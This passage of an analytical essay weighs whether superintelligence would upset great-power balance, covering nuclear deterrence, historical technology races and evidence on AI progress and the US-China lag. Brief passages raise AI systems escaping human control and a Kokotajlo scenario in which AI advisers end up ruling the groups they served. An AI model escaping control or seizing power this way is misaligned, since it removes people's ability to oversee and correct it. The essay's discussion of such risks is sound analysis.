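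This is a good objection to treating unlimited power as a premise for policy, but it doesn't show that an unforeseen method is impossible, or even very unlikely. A government could reasonably give such a method a 5 percent chance and spend money on backups without bombing data centres. But nobody can say how large a lead in AI would be needed to find a method that nobody can describe, so the possibility of one is weak support for the claim that a few months would be enough.

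The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that today's nuclear arsenals would only give a state without comparable AI time to improve its forces, and that it could not improve them fast enough to avoid eventually losing its power. Fearon thinks that even a state without AGI would have many ways to respond. The main disagreement is over whether cheap countermeasures would keep working as the attacker's AI improved. Decoys have a good record against human analysts, but that is little evidence of how well they would work against a superintelligence.

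### A race between AI and the countermeasures

Winter-Levy thinks much depends on whether AI produces new military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. The tracking was never good enough to make a disarming strike possible, but the episode shows that a nuclear power can fall behind for years.

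AI could open a similar window without anyone noticing. If the United States suddenly became much better at analysing the satellite data it already collects, China might not find out in time. By contrast, filling the oceans with sensors would be visible and slow.

So gradual progress in AI probably favours deterrence, though deterrence does not require rivals to stay close. A country five years behind in AI could keep a secure arsenal if it had time to build decoys and quieter submarines. In a fast takeoff, a country three months behind might be vulnerable for those three months. Even if the United States had that lead over China and could prepare an attack in time, the president would have to trust an AI's assessment that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, and order a strike with hundreds of nuclear warheads on that basis. The United States never launched a nuclear attack on the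 Soviet Union, even when it alone had the bomb.

### The cost of keeping deterrence alive

Measures that preserve deterrence can make an accidental war more likely. Goldstein and Salib mention giving more people the authority to launch, or building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. Both would make it harder to disarm a country by killing its leaders, but also easier for one rogue officer or one faulty sensor to start a nuclear war.

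Horowitz argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. The danger is greatest when people trust a new system more than it deserves. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated it as a malfunction. A future officer might be less willing to overrule an AI, and a country afraid of losing its missiles might allow less time to question a warning. Horowitz writes about specific military uses of AI rather than AGI, but a rival with superintelligence would give states even more reason to worry about their ability to retaliate.

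*Against racing to AGI* argues that as disarming attacks become more feasible, every nuclear power has to assume that its own arsenal is at greater risk, even if no rival has yet decided to attack. The political scientist Karl Mueller warns that leaders may also react to capabilities that a rival doesn't have.

### What a secure arsenal would not prevent

Nuclear deterrence mostly protects a state's most important interests. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* lists recent cases in which deterrence failed to prevent conventional attacks on nuclear powers. Ukraine has hit targets deep inside Russia, including some connected with its nuclear forces, and Iran has fired missiles at Israeli cities. India and Pakistan struck far across each other's borders in May 2025. None of these attacks was an attempt to conquer a nuclear state, so they don't contradict Fearon, but they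 show how much fighting can occur short of attempted conquest.

AI could change the outcome of such wars. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI would favour defenders overall once more than one state had it, because attackers have to cross open ground while machines search for them. Goldstein and Salib warn that an AGI superpower might start more proxy wars, since it could expect to win them. States without nuclear weapons would have no deterrent of their own. Japan, for instance, would have to rely on an American promise to fight for it.

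Economic coercion is harder to judge. Fearon argues that a nuclear state can answer any sufficiently serious threat by raising the risk of nuclear war. Winter-Levy adds that sanctions and cyberattacks have a very mixed record against such states. Their arguments seem right for a single large demand. But if China's industries came to depend on American AI one at a time, no single step would be worth a nuclear crisis, and the United States might still gain a great deal of influence over China.

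Propaganda raises a similar problem, since a government can't credibly threaten nuclear war over messages whose source it can't prove. Fearon thinks AI is more likely to spread distrust than to make whole populations believe whatever its owner wants. Distrust would still weaken a government, and having more nuclear-armed submarines wouldn't prevent that.

He considers small groups with biological weapons a greater danger. He is sure that if AI let anyone design a deadly, contagious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Threats of retaliation work poorly against people who have no territory or whom nobody can identify. The United States and China would have a common interest in keeping such capabilities away from such groups, much as the United States and the Soviet Union had in limiting nuclear proliferation. Controlling AI would be harder, because the same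 AI would have enormous value in medicine and other legitimate research.

Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act as independent agents, and his argument doesn't easily extend to them. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening something the other side values and can't protect, and an AI that had escaped human control would have no cities to lose. It might also be running on computers in the country that wanted to destroy it. The United States could lose control of an AI in Virginia even if all its submarines were safely hidden.

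## What earlier technologies did to the balance of power

A country can lose its power while keeping its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991, but its economy had fallen far behind and its republics wanted to leave. Whether AI could shift power in a similar way is partly a question about history. People who expect little change cite electricity and cars, while people who expect dominance cite the Gulf War and the Spanish conquest of Mexico.

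No single case can show what superintelligence would do, but one counterexample can disprove a general rule. Industrialization was gradual and still upset the balance of power, so a technology does not have to arrive suddenly to do so. A sharp lead does not always bring dominance either, since the United States did not rule the world in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

### Electricity, cars and computers

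Astral Codex Ten makes the case for little change by looking at who won earlier technological "races". Thomas Edison perhaps won the one for electricity, but his descendants didn't become rulers. Karl Benz in Germany and Henry Ford in Detroit both have a claim to the car, yet Toyota is now as important as either of their companies. Britons and Americans pioneered the computer, but Taiwan is now the centre of chip manufacturing. Each technology took decades to mature, and every developed country eventually had it. These examples show that inventing a technology doesn't make a country dominant.

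The post also claims that the overall balance of power didn't change, and this claim is much harder to defend. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) traces how armies and navies adopted electricity from the 1870s to the Second World War. The gains built up slowly and came from searchlights, telephones, radio and electrically fired guns. Inventors and journalists had expected a war-winning weapon, such as an electric death ray. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who championed electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

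Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, the Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Russians lacked the skills to encrypt their radio messages, so the Germans knew the Russian marching orders. The Russian military had tried hard to modernize by training scientists, paying for research and buying more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own, and the war cut off its imports of crucial parts.

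To check whether Russia was simply backward in everything, Ding and Dafoe compared its electrification with its submarines. They found that it had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some of them as good as any in the world. A submarine fleet needs a fairly small group of specialists, whereas an electrified army needs electricians everywhere. They admit that this is only one comparison, but it is a real problem for the idea that a follower can always steal a technology and catch up, because stealing the design of a dynamo doesn't give a country an electrical industry.

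Electricity also changed what factories could produce. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent by 1919. During the Second World War American industry built more than 250,000 planes, more than Britain and Germany combined. Cars had a similar effect. Benz's invention of the car gave Germany no special advantage, but by 1944 Ford's Willow Run plant in the United States was using car-industry methods to finish nearly one bomber an hour.

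### Industrialization

The Industrial Revolution is the best counterexample to the claim that gradual progress doesn't affect great-power competition. It happened slowly. For much of the 18th century, steam engines mainly pumped water out of mines, and they began to power factories, railways and ships only in the 19th. British output per person probably grew by less than 1 percent a year in the decades around 1800.

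By 1842 Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War, partly with steam-powered gunboats. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1800 to about 6 percent in 1900. Small differences in growth can produce a shift this large if they last long enough. If two economies start at the same size and one grows a percentage point faster each year, it will be about 2.7 times as large as the other after a century.

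Industrial technology spread very unevenly. Germany and the United States caught up with Britain in a few generations, while China took until the late 20th century to become an industrial power. Today's China is much closer to the AI frontier than Qing China was to the industrial frontier, so Qing China's experience is probably a more useful warning for countries that have neither the chips nor the engineers to compete than for China today.

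### Ding's theory of diffusion

Some countries gained more than others from the same inventions. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy becomes the most productive, whoever invented it. In his view, this requires a large supply of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant scientists. He thinks a common alternative explanation is mostly wrong, namely that a country rises by dominating the newest industries, such as textiles in 1800 or chemicals in 1900, and profiting from the monopoly.

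Ding has three main historical cases:

- **Britain in the First Industrial Revolution.** Mechanics' institutes held night lectures, and the country trained a large class of engineers who put machines into one industry after another.
- **The United States and Germany in the Second.** German chemists made the celebrated discoveries. The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories and overtook Britain. Ding notes that American firms had pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars.
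- **Japan in the late 20th century.** Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, recalls how American policymakers in the 1980s feared that Japan would use its lead in consumer electronics and semiconductors to become the top economic power. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which enjoyed a productivity boom in the 1990s.

On this theory, a lead of a few months in the best AI models matters little, but AI could still change the balance of power, since the United States overtook Britain through this kind of slow process. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because its computer scientists work throughout the economy. He complains that American policymakers are fixated on stopping breakthroughs from leaking to China.

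*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. The reviewers admire the history but doubt that the theory can guide anyone now. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, since nobody knows in advance which technologies will spread everywhere. And if the effects take decades, a country may be on course to lose its position long before any politician has a reason to act. Ding replies that researchers can partly identify such technologies early by counting how many different kinds of patents mention them. He adds that governments can at least learn from history what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would become AI engineers in America.

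Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise an objection that seems more serious. They want to know which kinds of schools and institutions spread technology well, judged without looking at who won, and Ding concedes that he doesn't specify this. The argument therefore risks being circular, because almost any feature of the winner's education system can look like the right one afterwards. Wei and Solingen also point out that Ding concentrates on what happens inside each country, although countries depend on foreign suppliers and rivals can block the spread of technology. For example, China could train millions of AI engineers and still be short of chips.

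The Japanese case is also weaker evidence than it looks. David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had far fewer people. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so Japan would have needed twice the output per person to match the American economy. Ding answers that Japan's GDP still reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s, higher than the roughly 65 percent he gives for China today. That shows the fear of Japan was reasonable, but not that Japan would have overtaken the United States if it had made better use of computers. By Kang's reasoning, China could match the American economy with only a quarter of America's output per person.

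### The American nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb arrived suddenly. Nobody had one in June 1945, and in August two of them destroyed two Japanese cities. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. Astral Codex Ten says this brief dominance was enough to win the Second World War. That probably overstates the bomb's role, since Germany had surrendered before the first test and Japan was already close to defeat.

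America's nuclear monopoly achieved surprisingly little after the war. The Soviet Union helped communists take power across Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. President Truman responded by flying in food and coal. Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it never attacked.

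One reason for this restraint was that the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and dropping them all might not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The other was that few Americans wanted to kill millions of people to prevent a threat that might never materialize.

The case refutes the simple idea that a country with sole control of a revolutionary weapon will dominate the rest. It is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to produce many new weapons and the factories to build them in huge numbers. It also does not show how a less restrained government would have behaved. If Stalin had held the monopoly, the outcome might have been very different.

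### The Gulf War and limited wars

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a lead in military technology matters. According to Situational Awareness, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. Its soldiers had plenty of time to dig in, and attackers normally need three to five times as many troops as entrenched defenders. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the outcome to the coalition's 20 to 30 year lead in technologies such as guided bombs, night sights and early stealth aircraft.

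A technology that improves gradually can still leave the follower far behind. Decades of steady improvements in its opponents' military technology left Iraq almost helpless, though each one alone might have left it only slightly worse off.

Technology was only part of the explanation. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had bombed it for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The military analyst Stephen Biddle later argued that the coalition's weapons were so devastating partly because Iraqi units made basic mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. A more skilful army with the same old tanks might have done much better. The coalition had also already built its weapons and spent years training with them, whereas a country with a one-year lead in AI research would still have to do both.

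The coalition set out only to free Kuwait. It did so and stopped, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. Most wars are limited in this way, though the Napoleonic Wars and the two World Wars were not. A government commits part of its strength to a particular aim and gives up or settles if its losses get too high, so the outcome depends on how much each side cares as well as on who has the better weapons.

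The American economy was around a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, and the United States spent about $2.3 trillion on the war there, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. The United States could have done far more damage than it did, but no American government thought Afghanistan was worth it. Similarly, the Eisenhower administration discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea in 1953, but accepted an armistice that left the country divided.

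This is a good reason not to assume that the country with the best AI would win its wars. But AI could also change what keeps wars limited. A government that sends robots loses fewer soldiers, so its voters may put up with a long war. A richer country can also afford more wars. During the Cold War, the United States could support its allies and proxies for longer than the Soviet Union could. A war over superintelligence itself might not stay limited if both sides believed the loser would be at the winner's mercy.

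### Cortés and his allies

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors, whom they call "overwhelming" to the Aztecs. The conquest did produce lasting dominance, since Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries, but "overwhelming" misleadingly describes how it happened.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) recounts how Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses. For his final assault the next year, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. By then smallpox had killed many people on all sides. Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532, but he arrived during a civil war and a plague.

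Kokotajlo doesn't think disease was essential. After readers pressed him on this, he added a caveat that conquests by such small forces might happen only in times of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Plague played no part in Albuquerque's success, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. His victories show that a small force could win without an epidemic, but holding ports is much easier than conquering an empire, so they don't show that Cortés could have conquered the Aztecs without one.

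The conquistadors had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors could have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons and gone home. He guesses that the conquistadors' other advantage was experience, which made them good at strategy and at playing local factions against each other. They had many local allies, which suggests that diplomacy mattered at least as much as weapons.

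The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is a poor precedent for a contest between the United States and China. The Aztecs knew nothing about Europe, while China has studied the United States for decades and has nuclear weapons. The conquest fits the loss-of-control view better. Kokotajlo imagines AI advisers that help one group of people defeat another and end up in charge of both. The conquest also gives small countries reason to doubt that backing the winning superpower would keep them safe, because the Spanish broke their treaties with their allies after the Aztecs were beaten and ruled them too.

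### When the technology can do research

None of these technologies could invent the next one. Steam engines drained the coal mines that fuelled more steam engines, and machine tools made better machine tools, but people still had to think of the improvements. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". If they are right, it would bring forward the next several inventions on the scale of electricity or the bomb, and a country that fell behind in AI could then fall behind in other technologies too.

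Research by AI could also upset Ding's theory, which relies on how long it takes to train engineers. Unlike a dynamo, a sufficiently capable AI could teach the engineers or do much of their work. In their review, Wei and Solingen ask whether this might make AI unique, with its ability to copy itself driving its own spread. Countries that follow might benefit as much as those that lead. If Russia in 1914 could have stolen an AI able to do the work of a million electrical engineers, it would have needed far fewer technical schools, although it would still have needed copper and factories.

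Ding and Dafoe suggested in 2021 that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledged that this lag seems to have shortened with successive technologies, and that some AI systems, unlike electricity, can act autonomously. If AI can do most of the engineering needed to put AI to use, those effects will arrive well before the 2050s.

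But some of the delay came from officers' resistance rather than a shortage of engineers. The US Navy could have adopted radio as early as 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority. Radio let an admiral on land give orders to a captain at sea, who had until then commanded independently. A better radio would not have removed that objection. It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson to overcome the resistance. A government that was frightened enough of a rival's AI might push its own officers just as hard without waiting for a war.

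## How fast AI is improving and how far rivals trail

AI could shorten the delays that slowed electricity, though only if it could do long, difficult engineering work by itself. Researchers' several measures of progress toward that ability all show large improvements since 2022, but they differ on when progress sped up and by how much.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. It has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them to find out how long they take a person. It then gives each task to an AI model six times. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent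 chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, and that the model usually finishes several times faster.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024. In January 2026 it revised its tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months, or nearly a sevenfold increase each year.

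METR's test is running out of tasks that are hard enough for the latest models. Its range for Claude Opus 4.6 was five to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest problems in the test. METR (2026) had already said that the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours and warned that any reading above that was unreliable. METR titled its November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

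Critics also doubt that the horizon means much. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls a 50 percent success rate a low bar; an accountant, for example, would need to be right far more often. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most work and that its human testers know less about each task than an employee would.

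These are good reasons not to take "12 hours" literally, but weaker reasons to doubt the trend. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be misleading only if the error grew with newer models. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it does, citing data on real work inside OpenAI and Google that fall further behind the benchmark forecasts every month.

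### How well AI predicts text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models, all measured on OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing among about 2.1.

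In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

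This doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Loss ignores everything that happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It also ignores the benefit a model gets from reasoning in writing before it answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He compared loss with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

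| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, although o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3. OpenAI's models therefore improved a great deal while their loss hardly moved, so a chart of loss alone makes their progress look much slower than it was.

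The sudden fall in 2026 may also be partly due to OpenAI catching up after a delay. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of new chips within a few months. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, with automation playing a smaller part, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. If this is right, some of the acceleration will end once OpenAI has worked through the backlog.

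There are also doubts about the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord thinks the shape of the graph may be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect comparisons. Some text is also impossible to predict, so loss can only fall so far, and nobody knows where that floor is. Near it, a small improvement in loss might reflect a large one in ability.

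### When progress sped up

The date of the acceleration differs between benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's horizon began growing about 40 percent faster in October 2024. Both changes came around the time companies began to train models to reason at length. When Epoch AI compared four measures, three showed an acceleration. The exception was based on a test called WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers may not have trained their models for such conditions.

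The loss record bends sharply in early 2026, while the indexes for public models bend in 2024 and then stay roughly on trend. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that the measures differ because models vary in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). That skill shows up in benchmark scores but not in loss. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR reviews less than its full reports.

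The disagreement matters less than it seems to for the first step of the argument that superintelligence would change little. All these measures fit a world in which each model is somewhat better than the last, rather than one in which an ordinary system becomes godlike overnight. But they also show that "gradual" progress can mean going from four-minute tasks to 12-hour tasks in less than three years.

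### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Gradual improvement in AI can produce results abruptly, as it did in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved math problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began to produce major discoveries, with answers arriving one after another.

On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes one result, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the problems that computers can't solve even approximately in a reasonable time. In November AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. People had worked on some of these problems for generations, so AI's ability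 here is superhuman in the ordinary sense.

AI progress is also uneven. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) says the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check many proofs automatically, whereas a better submarine sensor has to be tested at sea.

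But the results suggest that even a small gap could matter. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission, and got a loss of 0.819. At the 2026 rate of improvement, that is less than five months behind a model at 0.76. A company that far behind might have a model that looked nearly as good in everyday use and still have none of the breakthroughs. Mowshowitz cautions that lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematical ability, since everything else about the models was improving at the same time. Whatever the cause, OpenAI says nobody could have known in advance where on the scale the jump would happen.

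### The gap between American and Chinese models

By one measure, the United States barely leads. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in rankings of human preference, in which people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The scores work like chess ratings, and the highest are around 1,500, so a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points. That means people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

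The percentage gap means little because the scale has no natural zero. If the organizers added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent, though people would vote as before. Votes are also a poor test of the hardest work. Two chatbots can both write a good wedding speech even if one is much better at mathematics, and most voters couldn't tell which of two long proofs was correct.

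The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, instead measures the gap in time. It estimates that Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind, which is close to Mallaby's eight. If time horizons double every 4.3 months, a model 6.5 months behind can manage tasks only about a third as long as the leading model can. This is compatible with Stanford's 2.7 percent, because a casual user could see almost no difference between two models that would perform very differently on a week of unsupervised programming.

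The measured gap also depends on which models are compared. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, looks at models that anyone can download and run. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first among them on one index. Comparing Kimi with the best American product is a fair test of what anyone can get for free, but a less certain guide to the best model in China, because a Chinese company could keep a better one to itself.

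American companies hold back some of their best models. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that when METR examined Anthropic's data, the company had three internal models better than any the public had seen. The model that wrote OpenAI's mathematics papers was also unreleased. Comparisons of public models therefore probably understate the American lead in the systems that would matter most in an intelligence explosion, unless Chinese developers hold back just as much.

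Microsoft's test used the same text and divided it into tokens the same way, so the two companies' numbers were directly comparable. A Chinese company can't easily run this test because the text is OpenAI's private code. Even if it had access, the result would show only how good its pretraining was.

### What distillation and chips do to the lag

The Institute for Progress also claims that, with a 16-fold American advantage in computing power, China would lag by about 13 months if it couldn't copy American models through distillation. That is twice the institute's estimate of the present lag. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so the claim implies that computing power and better algorithms together deliver the equivalent of one doubling about every three months. If that pace slowed, the same advantage in computing power would mean a longer lag.

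On these figures, cutting off copying would set China back by about half a year. That would help the United States, but the estimate gives no reason to expect a lead of several years. It also assumes that a shortage of chips leads directly to delay. Chinese engineers might find ways to do more with fewer chips, or the shortage might slow some kinds of research more than others.

Another reason for caution is that, according to Kaplan's post, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, and many with far fewer. In 2023 the American government chose that figure as the threshold at which developers should report a training run. If excellent models need no more than this, a country with fewer chips can still train one. It would be at a greater disadvantage in running thousands of experiments or millions of copies of the finished model.

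Distillation is also limited, because it requires access to the model being copied. If American companies waited a year to release their best models, Chinese developers could distil only older ones, and their lag might grow from 6.5 months towards 13.

Good evidence therefore supports the second step of the argument, that rivals stay close, for the models now on sale. But rivals are close partly because American companies sell their best models to the public, which those companies could stop doing.

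### When AI does the research

All these lag estimates describe a period in which people did most of the research. It is hard to tell how quickly that is changing. METR (2026) wrote in July that most tests of AI research used problems unlike those at leading companies, and that it was very difficult to run a reliable experiment comparing researchers with and without AI.

METR tried another method, comparing how much money AI and people each need to achieve the same improvement. It used a public contest in which volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to less than two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that further progress cost people roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, and older models achieved no real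 gain. The test was difficult because the volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements, but the results gave little sign that AI was about to take over this kind of work.

A few months later, after 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out more computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the most important number.

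Unreleased models make it hard to argue that AI progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

Another explanation for the acceleration needs no feedback loop. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that is still running, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Coding agents weren't good enough to explain the first doubling, which most people attribute to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. That would be a single gain that any competent rival could copy, not the start of an explosion. METR, which had far more data, thinks such causes may have started the acceleration but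 can't explain why it lasted.

Even if METR is right, automated research might not keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more research in total, and that research has to produce better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but he has changed his mind less about the second, since a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow progress later. He expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but thinks an intelligence explosion is only moderately more likely.

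Some discoveries also help only very large models. If an improvement barely matters in a small training run but makes a huge one four times as efficient, researchers with a fixed stock of chips may never benefit from it. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this would probably slow progress only slightly, but his conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress. He asks them to publish the data.

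The crucial unknown for great-power rivalry is still whether followers would speed up as much as the leader. Past data can't settle this, because past followers could buy or download AI almost as good as what the leaders used for their own research.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts are evidence of what informed people believe, but they shouldn't count as further measurements of progress, because many forecasters look at the same METR graphs as everyone else.

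In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers on when machines will outperform people at every task. The median answer from the 2,778 respondents was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Such a large change in one year shows that researchers' opinions on the date are not very firm.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel about a somewhat easier milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Both figures assume that AI reaches the milestone this century.

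The AI Futures Project forecasts much earlier dates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions, since AI could replace every AI researcher before it beat the best lawyers and therapists. The panel also answered before the mathematical results and METR's study of Anthropic. But the two-decade gap comes mostly from disagreement about whether automating AI research will quickly lead to AI that can do every other kind of work. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so its forecast shares the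 weaknesses of such estimates.

The accuracy of past forecasts gives some reason to listen to people with shorter timelines. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd was too cautious himself, predicting a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September.

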